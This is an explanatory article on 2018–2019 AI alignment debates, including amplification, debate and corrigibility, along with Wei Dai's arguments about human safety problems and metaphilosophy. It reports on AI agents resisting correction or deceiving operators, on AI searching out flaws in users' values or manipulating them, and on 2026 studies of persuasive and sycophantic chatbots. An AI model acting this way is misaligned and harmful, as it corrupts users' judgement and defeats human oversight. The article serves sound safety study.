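# Human safety problems and metaphilosophy as objections to prosaic alignment and agent foundations, 2018–2019

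## The two research programmes of 2018–2019 and the part people play in them

AI alignment is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies how to build very capable systems that do what people intend. Two programmes shaped much of its theory in 2018 and 2019. Researchers in prosaic alignment looked for safe ways to train powerful systems using roughly the machine learning methods of the day. Researchers in agent foundations thought that nobody yet understood reasoning, goals and agency well enough to attempt that, so they worked on the theory first. Between April 2018 and February 2019, Wei Dai, Alex Zhu and others raised an objection that applied to both programmes. Every proposal relied on people at some point, and the critics doubted that people were reliable enough for that role.

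### What the two programmes proposed

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, had been writing about "prosaic" AI since 2016. By prosaic AGI he meant an artificial general intelligence (a system that can do roughly anything people can) built without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. He put the chance of this at better than one in ten. If it happened, he expected developers to train the system by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns through trial and error to raise a numerical score. He worried that a system running a company, with profit as its score, might make cheaper widgets but also sway legislators and extort competitors. The shareholders would gain for as long as they controlled the hardware, but nobody knew how to make the system pursue what they actually wanted instead of the score. Christiano thought researchers could start on this problem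 at once, because the ideas then under discussion hardly depended on the engineering details still to be worked out.

Agent foundations was the research programme of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, which Nate Soares ran and Eliezer Yudkowsky had co-founded. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, named three challenges: designing an agent that reliably pursues its goals, specifying goals worth pursuing, and making sure that the agent helps its programmers correct their mistakes. They used chess to explain why theory should come first. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere mechanism could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could play perfectly in principle, by searching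 the tree of possible moves and replies. No computer can search the whole tree, but without Shannon's description it is hard to explain why any practical shortcut should work. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar theoretical description of intelligence in general.

By 2018 much of this work went under the name of embedded agency. Textbook theory places an agent outside its environment, like a player looking down at a board, but a real AI is a small part of the world it reasons about and must also reason about itself. In MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018), Scott Garrabrant sorted the institute's alignment research into five categories. The one on modelling such a world included logical uncertainty, the question of how sure to be of a mathematical claim that one has not had time to prove. Decision theory, the study of how an ideal agent chooses, was another long-standing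 interest. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, Nate Soares (2018) called the purpose of the research "deconfusion". The results should let future developers think about alignment "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense", even if they don't tell anyone how to build an aligned AI.

The two camps disagreed about whether anyone could align a system produced by the machine learning of 2018. Soares thought such a system would be too opaque, even after great progress in making it robust. He pointed to evolution, which selected humans for genetic fitness and produced creatures who want ice cream and use birth control. Gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that trains a neural network, could likewise yield an AI whose internal targets differ from the ones its developers trained it to hit. Christiano had already answered the general claim that the problem was hopeless.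 He wrote that anyone who claims a problem has no solution is arguing against every solution anybody might find, and that the arguments he had seen were nowhere near rigorous enough for that. He added that if the problem was hopeless, people needed to know, because then only coordination among developers could prevent a catastrophe. The summary of AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* describes his disagreements with MIRI as messy, and nobody had yet made them precise.

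### Amplification and HCH: the person who supplies the answers

Some tasks, such as designing a transit system or setting economic policy, are too big for one person to perform or even evaluate. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed building a training signal for these tasks from smaller ones. A person $H$ receives a question $Q$ and may consult copies of the current AI model $X$. $H$ asks a useful sub-question $Q_1$, the model returns an answer $A_1$, and after a fixed number of such steps $H$ combines the results into a final answer $A$. Christiano et al. write $\mathrm{Amplify}^H(X)$ for the person and the copies working together, and they train $X$ to predict the answers this group produces. $H$ can then use the improved $X$ to answer somewhat harder questions, and the cycle repeats. This method is called iterated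 distillation and amplification (IDA), where amplification is the person working with the copies and distillation is training one model to reproduce what they do together. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes the simplest version, in which developers repeatedly train a model to imitate a human who has access to that same model.

Suppose $H$ is asked where to put a new hospital. $H$ might ask for travel times from each district, then for the price of each plot, and then weigh one against the other. $H$ has to judge how many minutes in an ambulance are worth a million pounds, because nothing else settles it. Christiano and colleagues write that the objective is implicit in how the person combines the sub-answers, which usually involves value judgements as well as facts. The training answers therefore come from the person, and whatever $H$ believes about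 good reasoning goes into the model. Their experiments did not test this part, because a hand-written program took the place of $H$. They used five toy problems, including finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers, and it needed tens of thousands of examples where the ordinary method needed tens of millions. But they say these results give no evidence about whether people can break up interesting real questions.

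HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH", is the theoretical limit of the procedure. In HCH, a person called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as he would if he had such a machine. He can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on down an enormous tree. Christiano (2018) republished the idea on 25 November of that year in *Humans Consulting HCH*, which describes HCH as the best precisely specified model then available of "a human's enlightened judgment", but also as a pretty problematic one. If Hugh cannot recognise a bad argument about ethics, no copy in the tree can recognise it either.

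### Debate: the person who judges

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gave the human an easier task. Two AI agents are shown a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements. A person then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and each agent is trained to win as often as it can. In the paper's example, the agents are asked where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one agent sees that nothing further will change the judge's mind and concedes. The judge has to follow only one line of argument and rebuttal, rather than compare every possible holiday.

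The scheme depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as empirical. If it holds, honest argument is the best strategy, and the agents can be far more capable than the person who judges them. Irving and colleagues make the second point with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources a computer needs to solve them. In the analogy, the judge is a fast program $H$. Alone, $H$ can settle only questions $q$ that are quick to compute. If one agent may offer it a solution $x$, it can settle any question whose solution is quick to check. If an opponent may then offer an objection $y$, it can settle questions of the form $\exists x\,\forall y\; H(q,x,y)$, that is, whether some solution survives every objection. With enough turns, and perfect play on both sides, the judge can settle any question in the class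 PSPACE, which covers everything a computer can solve in a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

All of that assumes the judge gets the last small step right. In the paper's main experiment the judge was again a program, which had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4 per cent of the time on random pixels and 88.9 per cent when an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing them. The authors also played a version by hand, with a person judging whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. They found it extremely difficult to lie, but they ran no formal trial. They acknowledged that a reader could accept the result for cats and dogs and still doubt it for complex moral questions.

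### Value learning: the person whose wishes the machine infers

In a third family of proposals, the AI works out what people value from what they say and do. Soares and Fallenstein thought some such method was vital because nobody can write down "beneficial behaviour" in a form that a machine could follow. The standard technique is inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from observed behaviour and looks for the score that would explain it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the score is given and the system finds behaviour that earns it.

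Christiano distinguished between narrow and ambitious value learning. Narrow value learning aims to learn what a person wants for the task at hand. For example, a household robot might watch someone tidy a kitchen and learn that the mugs go on the left and that nothing should block the door. Ambitious value learning aims to learn what the person ultimately wants of the world, well enough that a powerful AI could act on it without further instructions. MIRI similarly distinguished between aligning an AI for limited tasks and aligning one that acts entirely on its own, though Soares noted that Christiano thought narrow value learning was enough even for a strongly autonomous system.

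Here a person's behaviour serves as evidence of what she wants, and that evidence is ambiguous. If someone on a diet eats a third doughnut, she may have wanted it or her willpower may have failed, and the behaviour looks the same either way. To tell the two apart, the AI needs a model of how people go wrong. Christiano and colleagues objected to the approach in their amplification paper on the grounds that a machine would have to predict what people would prefer if they were free of their mental limits, and no amount of data can confirm such a prediction because nobody observes the true preferences. Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, edited a sequence of posts on value learning that ran through the winter of 2018–2019, and became one of Dai's main interlocutors.

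### Corrigibility and intent alignment: the user who is in charge

Soares and Fallenstein wanted agents that would accept correction, because early mistakes in building advanced AI are inevitable. They expected agents to resist it by default. An agent with almost any goal will do worse at that goal if someone changes it, so the agent has a reason to deceive its operators or resist them. A corrigible AI does not resist. For example, if a corrigible AI manages a hospital's records and learns that its operators mean to replace its software, it tells them what might break and then lets them go ahead, even if it calculates that the old version serves patients better. Christiano used "corrigible" more broadly, for an AI that also actively tries to keep its operators informed and in control.

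His definition of alignment follows from the same picture of a willing assistant. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, Christiano (2018) calls an AI $A$ aligned with an operator $H$ when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". He first published this in April 2018, and it reached more readers when the LessWrong forum republished it in November. He later preferred the term "intent alignment", which he also used in a December 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP (2021). The definition depends on what the AI is trying to do, so an AI that buys apples because it believes its operator likes them counts as aligned even if the operator prefers oranges. The same applies when the AI makes moral or psychological errors. Christiano separates getting an AI to try to do the right thing from working out which thing is right, and leaves the second outside the definition. He also concedes that "what H wants"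 is even harder to define than "trying", and that finding a usable meaning for it is part of the problem. In a talk from his time at OpenAI, he treated alignment as one part of a broader project of making AI go well.

In a comment on the post, Shah recast the definition as a split between motivation and competence: first build an AI that means well, then make it good at what it does. He placed the urgent work under motivation. Dai liked the split but objected to the ranking, because it put two problems he considered crucial, helping people understand their own values and protecting those values from manipulation, in the less urgent half. Christiano agreed that a definition shouldn't implicitly set priorities and regretted writing in the post that the excluded problems were less urgent, though he still thought so for other reasons. In all these schemes, the human is the user whom the AI obeys,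 and an obedient AI can do no better than its user's considered wishes unless it helps improve them.

### Agent foundations: the researcher who settles the theory

MIRI's programme relies on researchers to get the question right before the AI exists. They choose which theorems about ideal agents matter and decide when a definition of good reasoning is the right one, although the truth of a theorem doesn't depend on them. Soares and Fallenstein thought that some of the work could not safely be delegated to machines. If people already understand ideal Bayesian inference, the rule for updating probabilities on evidence, they can ask an AI to find faster approximations to it. If nobody had invented probability theory, they could hardly ask an AI to find good ways of revising their confidence, because they wouldn't know what they were asking for.

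### Wei Dai and Alex Zhu

Dai is a computer engineer who proposed b-money, a forerunner of Bitcoin, in 1998. In alignment circles he was better known for updateless decision theory, which MIRI counts among the ideas its research built on. Zhu, who posted as "zhukeepa", had questioned Christiano at length about his plans and wrote an FAQ on them in 2018.

Their case against relying on people rests on two worries. The first is that people are unsafe, since a person who judges well in familiar surroundings may judge badly in strange ones or under manipulation. Issawiki's *Human safety problem* defines this kind of fault as the human counterpart of an AI safety problem. The second is that people are poor at philosophy, and an advanced AI may have to act on questions about value, reason and knowledge that no one can reliably answer. Either fault could reach an AI through the person who supplies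 its training answers, the judge, the person whose wishes it infers, the user it obeys, or the researcher who settled its theory.

The main texts appeared within eleven months, and much of the argument took place in the comments beneath them. In April 2018, Christiano first posted his definition and Zhu published *Metaphilosophical competence can't be disentangled from alignment*. Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophical reasoning is and why it works when it does. The debate paper came out in May and the amplification paper in October. MIRI published an account of its new directions on 22 November, and the HCH post was re-run three days later. In December, Dai set out the first worry in two posts, *Three AI Safety Related Ideas* and *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*. Shah's value learning sequence ended on 3 February 2019. That month, Dai turned to the second worry with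 *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* and *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*.

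## How human judgement fails in new conditions and under manipulation

Dai's two posts on unsafe humans appeared on 13 and 16 December 2018, according to LessWrong's topic page *Human-AI Safety*. The later one, *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, describes two ways AI could corrupt people's values, which means changing them in ways those people would reject on careful reflection. An AI could do this by accident while helping its user, or someone could deliberately use an AI to do it to other people.

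### The analogy with machine faults

The argument starts from two known weaknesses of machine learning. The first is that a program learns from a limited set of examples and often fails when conditions change, a change researchers call distributional shift. A driving system that learned on dry roads may misjudge its stopping distance on snow. The second is the adversarial example, an input designed to make the program fail. An attacker can alter a photograph of a panda so slightly that no person would notice, and a program that recognised the original will label the altered version a gibbon.

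Dai saw no reason why human values should be free of these weaknesses. Human judgement also developed under a narrow range of conditions. People learned what is fair or cruel from living among others with ordinary bodies, lifespans and amounts of power, so their judgement of anything else is untested. An AI that faithfully carries out its user's wishes could still take her far outside those conditions, or offer her something that happens to exploit a flaw in her judgement. The outcome could be terrible even though the AI would count as aligned in Christiano's sense.

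Dai asked why he seemed to be the first to publicise such an obvious parallel. One commenter answered that researchers had discussed many of the pieces before, such as addictive technologies and the misuse of AI, though rarely as machine learning problems in humans. Christiano asked what the analogy added to the claim that people behave badly on some inputs, which hardly anyone disputed. Dai replied that it had changed his estimate of how common those inputs are. He used to think of human failures as something like software bugs, which appear in rare edge cases. Now he thought that people probably behave sensibly only in a small region of possible situations, and badly outside it. If he was right, an AI couldn't keep its user safe by avoiding a few known bad inputs, because almost any large change to the world would put her outside that region.

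Christiano agreed that deliberating correctly is hard, and "much harder than manipulating values". He described the remaining disagreement as mild and quantitative, about how important the problem was and how much anyone could do about it. He also thought the possible remedies looked quite different from those for machine learning. For example, developers can retrain an image classifier on the pictures that fooled it, but they can't retrain a voter in the same way. Neither he nor Dai had a measurement of the safe region's size.

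Shah thought the analogy was weaker than it seemed. He expected people's quick, intuitive value judgements to be horribly wrong outside their current surroundings. But he thought people should be able to notice when a situation is strange, because they can also reason slowly and explicitly and know something about the limits of their own knowledge. Dai accepted that intuition and explicit reasoning can check each other, and that people feel confused when the two disagree, but he thought this check was too weak to rely on. Both can err in the same direction, as when people reason their way to a conclusion they already wanted, or people can trust one so strongly that it overrides the other. People who feel confused also don't learn from the feeling what to do next. Dai counted Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults as cases where human persuaders had already overcome this check, and he doubted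 that it would work against a much more powerful optimiser.

Shah had a good reply to part of this. Explicit reasoning has worked well in environments very unlike the one in which humans evolved, whereas the adversarial examples that fool image classifiers are very close to their training images. Human reasoning therefore looks much more robust than a classifier. But on balance he agreed that some arguments are probably both extremely persuasive and wrong. He also mentioned the machine learning finding that an image that fools one network tends to fool networks of other designs, so a second network is mostly useless as a check on the first. His evidence for explicit reasoning is also strongest in subjects like engineering, where mistakes are easier to detect than mistakes about values.

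### How a helpful AI could corrupt its user

Dai listed several ways this could happen without anyone intending it. An AI could give people so much power, so quickly, that their moral development can't keep up. Someone who could copy himself or redesign his own emotions would face decisions no earlier generation had to make, and Dai expected existing values to give essentially random answers to some of them. ESRogs, a commenter in a later discussion, distinguished everyday carelessness and malice from this worry that perhaps nobody stays careful and well-meaning with enough power and in a strange enough situation.

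Shah suggested that an advanced AI could easily learn from history that power corrupts and that people haven't liked it when it did. Dai answered that a program trained on past cases would have to recognise corruption caused by unprecedented technologies, which is another case of distributional shift. Shah had already conceded that he didn't know how to deal with dangers that don't appear in the historical record.

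An AI could also invent options that parts of human motivation can't resist. Dai's examples were stronger versions of addiction to video games and social media. A person might freely choose such an option repeatedly and still wish, on reflection, that nobody had offered it.

The danger is more general than addiction, because any system that looks for what people like may end up finding the flaws in their judgement. A simple formula shows why. Suppose a person's liking for an option $x$ is

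$$L(x) = V(x) + e(x),$$

where $V(x)$ is how much she would value the option after careful reflection and $e(x)$ is the error in her immediate reaction. If she chooses among ten familiar holidays, the errors are small and her favourite is probably a good choice. Now suppose a system searches ten million options, many of them bizarre, and brings her the one with the highest $L(x)$. Among so many strange options there will be some with an enormous $e(x)$, and the search favours exactly those. In Dai's terms, the system is in effect searching for adversarial examples on her values, even though its developers only wanted to find out what she likes.

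The same thing can happen with arguments. A user might ask an AI whether she has duties to people who don't exist yet, and the AI might generate the argument she finds most convincing. If that argument is wrong, she acquires a false moral belief by asking a sensible question. Dai stressed that this could happen at the user's request or while the AI was sincerely trying to help her.

He conceded that people would invent new addictions and other disruptive technologies even without AI, but he expected AI to make matters worse because, by default, it would speed up these inventions more than the understanding of how to handle them safely.

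A reader objected that an AI with Dai's values would share his dislike of value corruption and, being much smarter, would find ways to avoid it. Dai replied that other users may not have thought of the problem or may not care much about it, and that in some alignment schemes the AI would adopt their level of concern. He didn't want those people corrupted either. Even a careful user's AI would face many choices it couldn't settle alone, and asking her might corrupt her. If the AI were very cautious, it might do nothing or keep choosing poor options that seemed safe.

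### Instinct, reflection and the creatures in the game

In his post of 13 December, Dai called moral and philosophical reflection one of the safety mechanisms built into humans. Vladimir Slepnev, who posts as "cousin_it", thought instead that reflection was the danger, since it can lead anywhere, and that low-level instincts keep it in check. He gave the example of a person whose grand theory of society calls for killing a whole class of people to bring about a golden age, but who feels instinctively that killing so many people is wrong.

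Dai answered that gut instincts come from a very narrow set of data and can't be trusted beyond it. He asked Slepnev to imagine playing a game on a very powerful computer and discovering that the game has accidentally evolved a species of apparently sentient creatures. Most people's instinct is probably that the player may not shut the game down, because that looks like killing. Saving the game first seems to remove the objection, since the creatures are then like patients under anaesthetic. But if the player never plans to load the saved file, the creatures will never wake, and their state looks a lot like death even though the data on the disk are the same.

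In a harder case, the player can't save the game but knows the pseudorandom seed, the number from which the computer generated everything in it, so she could create exactly the same creatures again. It is hard to have any instinct about whether writing down that number keeps them alive, or whether it matters that she never intends to use it. Dai then supposed that every run of the game produces the same creatures and that other copies, elsewhere in the galaxy, will keep running forever. In another variation, two identical copies of the game are running on one computer and the player wants to close one. If we go by our instincts about killing, the survival of a twin doesn't excuse a murder, but if we go by our instincts about computer files, deleting a duplicate harms nobody. Finally, Dai asked what the player owes these creatures, and whether she must give them happier lives than they would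 naturally have.

Leaving the game on is not a safe choice for the player. If shutting it down would have been fine, she could be wasting a lot of resources that might have created more value elsewhere. If the creatures are suffering, she is also prolonging their suffering.

Another reader tried to answer the questions with a principle from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who opposes the irreversible destruction of knowledge, thoughts and perspectives. On this view the player may shut the game down only if she saves it first and there is some chance of resuming it. She may also delete identical copies if she needs the resources. Dai tested the principle on a universe containing only two isolated computers, with creature A living in one and creature B in the other. A can blow up B's computer for a small reward. A never had access to B's knowledge, so destroying B deprives A of nothing,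 and the principle seems to permit it. Dai then changed the case so that A can read B's memories and B is suffering terribly with no end in sight. Now the principle implies that A should keep B alive as a source of knowledge. Dai thought both answers wrongly ignore what the creatures experience, though he was very unsure about his own answers too. The reader replied that he had only claimed the principle makes sense in a variety of real-life situations, which is close to Dai's point about instinct.

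The example doesn't resolve Slepnev's worry that reflection can go wrong. Dai agreed that it does fairly often, but saw no alternative to learning to reflect better, including with help from AI. He later wrote that people should treat instinct and reflection as safety checks on each other. This works best in cases like Slepnev's, which involve mass killing, because that is familiar enough for instinct to be reliable. A player in the game who has a bad theory has no reliable instinct to check it against.

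### Whether values can be mistaken

One reader questioned whether a person's values can be flawed at all. An image classifier that calls a panda a gibbon is wrong because the animal is a panda, he argued, but there is no external standard for a person's values, since they are the standard for alignment. He also doubted that he would judge very unfamiliar situations at random. He expected to be indifferent between them, and thought that if an argument later changed his mind, it would probably have changed his beliefs about the facts rather than his values.

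Dai admitted that he had no formal answer and relied on the intuition that some values are more arbitrary than others. A value that someone learned as a child about a familiar situation, or one with a deep philosophical justification, seems less arbitrary than a value caused by a cosmic ray hitting her brain. A random reaction to an alien situation seems closer to the cosmic ray case, and Dai didn't think an AI should treat it as what she really wants. He also accepted part of the objection. People apply their values to mental models of the world, and they may be unable to form a model of a situation that is too alien. Some of the failures are therefore failures of belief rather than of values. He suggested that many ineffective charities might work like adversarial examples against the part of the brain that estimates how much good a donation does. The donor's values are fine, but she is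 wrong about what her money achieves.

Another commenter posed a dilemma. If people can never identify the situations in which their values fail, the problem is hopeless. If they can, their complete values already include the correction, and an AI that models them accurately will have it too. But someone may recognise a mistake only after years of thought or after an irreversible choice, and an AI that acts on her present judgement won't wait for her to recognise it. Dai wanted to use philosophical reasoning to work out how to extend values from the cases where they make sense to the cases where they don't. His proposal to have AI follow idealised humans was one way to allow time for that reasoning.

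### Deliberate manipulation

Dai expected a world with many AIs, some unaligned and some aligned to different people. Each owner would then have a strong incentive to use AI to change other people's values in his own favour, even if they lost more than he gained. Better alignment doesn't remove this incentive, because an AI that does what Alice wants will help her manipulate Bob if she would benefit from it.

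Dai thought the attacker would have the easier job because success can be measured. The attacker can check whether the target now accepts the intended values, or has started to behave in ways that benefit the attacker, and can train an AI to score well on that test. Training a defensive AI requires examples of manipulation and examples of useful information, and it is unclear how to tell them apart. Suppose a film about slaughterhouses persuades a man to give up meat. People may disagree about whether the film informed or manipulated him, even though they see the same change in his behaviour. A later commenter on Dai's post observed that the same change can be corruption under one ethical system and improvement under another. Bob could refuse all outside contact, even with other people, since they might be passing on an AI's messages. But Dai thought this would badly damage Bob's moral development,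 which depends on hearing from others.

Dai concluded that people with simple values would have an advantage. Someone who only wants to maximise the glory of his god believes he needs no further moral development, so he can tell his AI to block every message that might change his mind. Dai was uncertain about his own values, so he couldn't do the same. He said less about why simple values would help someone manipulate others, though a fixed message is presumably easier to promote than a set of doubts. He also admitted he might be willing to manipulate people whose values were very likely wrong, especially if they were trying to manipulate him.

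One commenter asked why Dai singled out values, when competing AIs could do harm in many other ways, such as by starting an arms race. Dai answered that AIs might avoid many conflicts if they became very good at cooperating, for example by merging into one system in a way each side could verify. But the terms of a merger would probably reflect how much power each side had before it, and he expected manipulation to shift power towards people with simple values.

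Shah hoped that people's own AIs would protect them against equally capable attackers. He added that defence might be much harder than offence, in which case this wouldn't help much, and that he was confused about the topic. Dai's claim about attack and defence rested only on argument, but it went largely unchallenged because nobody in these discussions proposed a way to separate manipulation from information.

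### Experiments on persuasion

Dai later wrote that he would love to see empirical evidence of how much of a problem human safety is. No experiment has come close to the evolving game, but researchers have since measured how conversations with AI change people's opinions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated it again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

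The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points further than the control conversation did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points further than the debaters. Later, 43 of the debaters came back for coaching, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but they still lost. The AI's lead disappeared only when the researchers limited it to human speed and length, with messages of about 50 words and a delay of a minute and a half. Without that limit, it wrote nearly 300 words almost instantly and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when it was slowed down.

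Two of these results support Dai's account of attack and defence. A before-and-after rating was enough to measure persuasion, and participants were very poor at telling true claims from false ones. Their sense that their partner had lied had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false, and false claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones. The systems were only instructed to persuade by providing information, and weren't trained to find a particular person's weak points, so the experiments don't show how people would cope with the heavier optimisation that Dai had in mind.

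The results are much less informative about values. Someone who changes her mind about a policy after reading thirty claims may simply have learned something, and Hackenburg and colleagues didn't ask whether participants would endorse the change on careful reflection. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the fourth experiment, participants decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The AI raised about 15 pence more per person than professional canvassers, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would make such changes last.

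### Flattery and distorted judgement

Chatbots offer a test of Dai's concern about searching for what people like, because developers train them partly on users' ratings. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter or agree with its user too much. They found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the writer to be at fault in every one of these posts, but the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of them on average.

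The researchers then tested how flattery affects users by asking 800 people to recall a real conflict from their own lives and discuss it over eight turns with either a flattering or a non-flattering chatbot. Those who talked to the flattering one rated themselves about 25 per cent more "in the right", roughly one point on a seven-point scale, and were about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in two further experiments, in which 1,605 people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a single reply. Whether participants believed the reply came from a person or an AI made no significant difference.

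People also preferred the chatbot that made their judgement worse. They trusted it more and were keener to use it again. In the preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that participants rated its answers 9 per cent higher in quality, and that these answers were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's point of view. A developer who trains a model on such ratings will tend to get more flattery, much as one would expect from Dai's argument.

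Still, these experiments measured only stated intentions right after one conversation, and did not check whether participants later apologised. In the live chats, no outsider judged who had been at fault in the quarrel, so some of the flattered participants may have been right. Even where flattery did mislead participants, it may have changed their beliefs about the quarrel rather than their values. A participant could still think that people should apologise when they have done wrong, but now believe that she did nothing wrong.

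Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI models to screen and rate 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude during one week of December 2025. The ratings separately covered the potential for three kinds of harm: a false picture of reality, value judgements that aren't the user's own, and actions that conflict with the user's values. Severe potential for a false picture of reality appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, for example where Claude confirmed a user's belief that government agents were persecuting him. Severe potential for the other two was rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in ten thousand. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of harm. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe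 potential for harm got more approval than average.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. They found evidence of distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018 per cent. Some users, for instance, had sent messages that Claude drafted and later wrote that "it wasn't me". The study found no case of distorted value judgement, but this is weak evidence of safety. Transcripts rarely show what someone's values were beforehand, and the method relied on signs such as regret, which a user whose values had changed might not feel.

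The paper illustrates this kind of harm with a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. She knows the forest matters ecologically, but while talking to an AI she comes under unconscious pressure to accept that economic needs should come first. The conversation helped her if she would have reached the same view after careful thought and corrupted her values if she would not have, but the transcript could be the same in both cases.

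## Why hard philosophical questions matter, and what it would take to automate philosophy

A person may not know how much a forest is worth, or what a player owes the creatures in a game, even if nobody has flattered or manipulated them. In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, Wei Dai (2019) treated this ignorance as a separate reason to worry about AI. He first wrote the post as a comment, because a list of arguments for the importance of AI safety had left his out.

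### The premises and the conclusion

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A good long-term future requires getting many philosophical questions right.
2. People find these questions hard to answer.
3. Dai and others can think of only five ways for AI to go well in spite of this.
4. All five are hard to carry out without something going wrong, because people's judgement is unreliable, developers compete, and coordination is difficult.
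5. Therefore, even if everything else about an AI is right, the future may still go badly.

Some of the questions are about value, such as whether insects or learning programs count morally. Others come from the alignment schemes. When Shah said that much of the argument wasn't specific to AI, Dai replied that MIRI's approach needs answers about decision theory and logical uncertainty. Christiano's approach needs an account of corrigibility and of how a small core of reasoning could handle any question.

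### Five ways for AI to go right

Dai originally knew of three ways, and other people later suggested two more. The most direct is to solve all the important problems in advance and program the answers into the AI. This works only if philosophers finish before the engineers do, and if their answers are precise enough to write as a program. Dai had long doubted that philosophers would finish in time. In his July 2010 post *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*, he estimated that they had only decades, and philosophers have already worked on some of these problems for thousands of years.

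Developers could instead solve metaphilosophy and build an AI that does philosophy for itself. Dai set a high standard for this: understanding philosophical reasoning as well as people understand mathematical reasoning. Mathematicians can say what a proof is and write a program that checks one, but nobody can do the same for arguments about what makes a life worth living. Williamson (2025), in *Reflecting on One's Own Philosophical Practice*, defines metaphilosophy as philosophical reflection on philosophy itself, and so as part of the subject. Because metaphilosophy is part of philosophy, Dai concluded that if people have made little progress on it by the time AI reaches human level, the AI probably won't be much help with it either.

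An AI might also get its philosophy from people, by learning how they reason or by simulating them and adopting their conclusions. The first method works only if people's behaviour reveals how they reason, which Dai doubted. The second works only if the simulated people would reach good answers given safe surroundings and plenty of time. Dai was more hopeful about this, but he suspected that building the simulation would raise hard philosophical problems. He also wanted the AI to start using this method early, because an AI that begins by obeying its user and only later switches to following idealised humans probably won't undo any corruption of the user's values in the meantime.

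The fourth way is the long reflection, in which everyone agrees to stop technological progress after AI arrives but before anyone settles space, and people then spend thousands or millions of years on philosophy. This works only if every country and company stops and none breaks the agreement later. Dai thought it fairly likely that people would need at least a hundred years, and a pause of that length seemed to him about as hard to arrange as one of a million years.

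In the last scenario, AIs obey their users. Some users care about getting philosophy right, and their AIs protect them and get them a fair share of the universe until they find the answers. This works only if there are enough such users to make the future mostly good and nobody's ignorance causes a disaster in the meantime. Dai had written about human safety problems partly to show how hard it would be to keep these users safe. Another commenter, Gurkenglas, pointed out that fair shares create another problem, since everyone might be horrified by what someone else does with their share. Shah was still most optimistic about this option.

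The fourth premise is weaker than it looks, because only one of the five has to work. If each had an independent one in five chance, at least one would succeed with probability $1-(4/5)^5$, or about 67 per cent. But the chances clearly aren't independent, since a race between AI companies would leave less time for philosophy, make a long pause less likely, and reward them for selling AIs that give careless users whatever they ask for. Dai wrote that the two later suggestions had made him slightly more optimistic.

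### Whether the list only shows a lack of imagination

A commenter called Shmi objected that saying there are only so many ways to do something, outside a mathematical proof, usually shows a lack of imagination. Dai replied that he had listed the ways he and others could think of and had never claimed there were no more. He asked whether it was useful evidence of a problem's difficulty if people had worked on it for some time and every plausible approach looked difficult. Shmi agreed that it was, especially if those people had already solved similar problems. Shmi's example was that many physicists tried to apply quantum theory to gravity in the 1950s and 1960s, after physicists had succeeded with electromagnetism, and had made very little progress half a century later.

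Shmi also gave an opposing example from quantum electrodynamics, the quantum theory of light and electric charge. Theorists had found that its equations break down at extremely high energies, and Soviet physicists rejected the whole approach for years because of this flaw. Other physicists found ways to calculate around it, and the theory became the most precise in physics, though it remains mathematically inconsistent. Shmi strongly suspected that AI alignment researchers could likewise make adequate progress without first resolving all the philosophical difficulties.

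This is a good precedent for engineering problems, but a weaker one for Dai's. Physicists knew their workaround was adequate because its predictions matched their measurements. If an AI worked around the question of whether a simulated creature can suffer, nobody could check its answer against a measurement.

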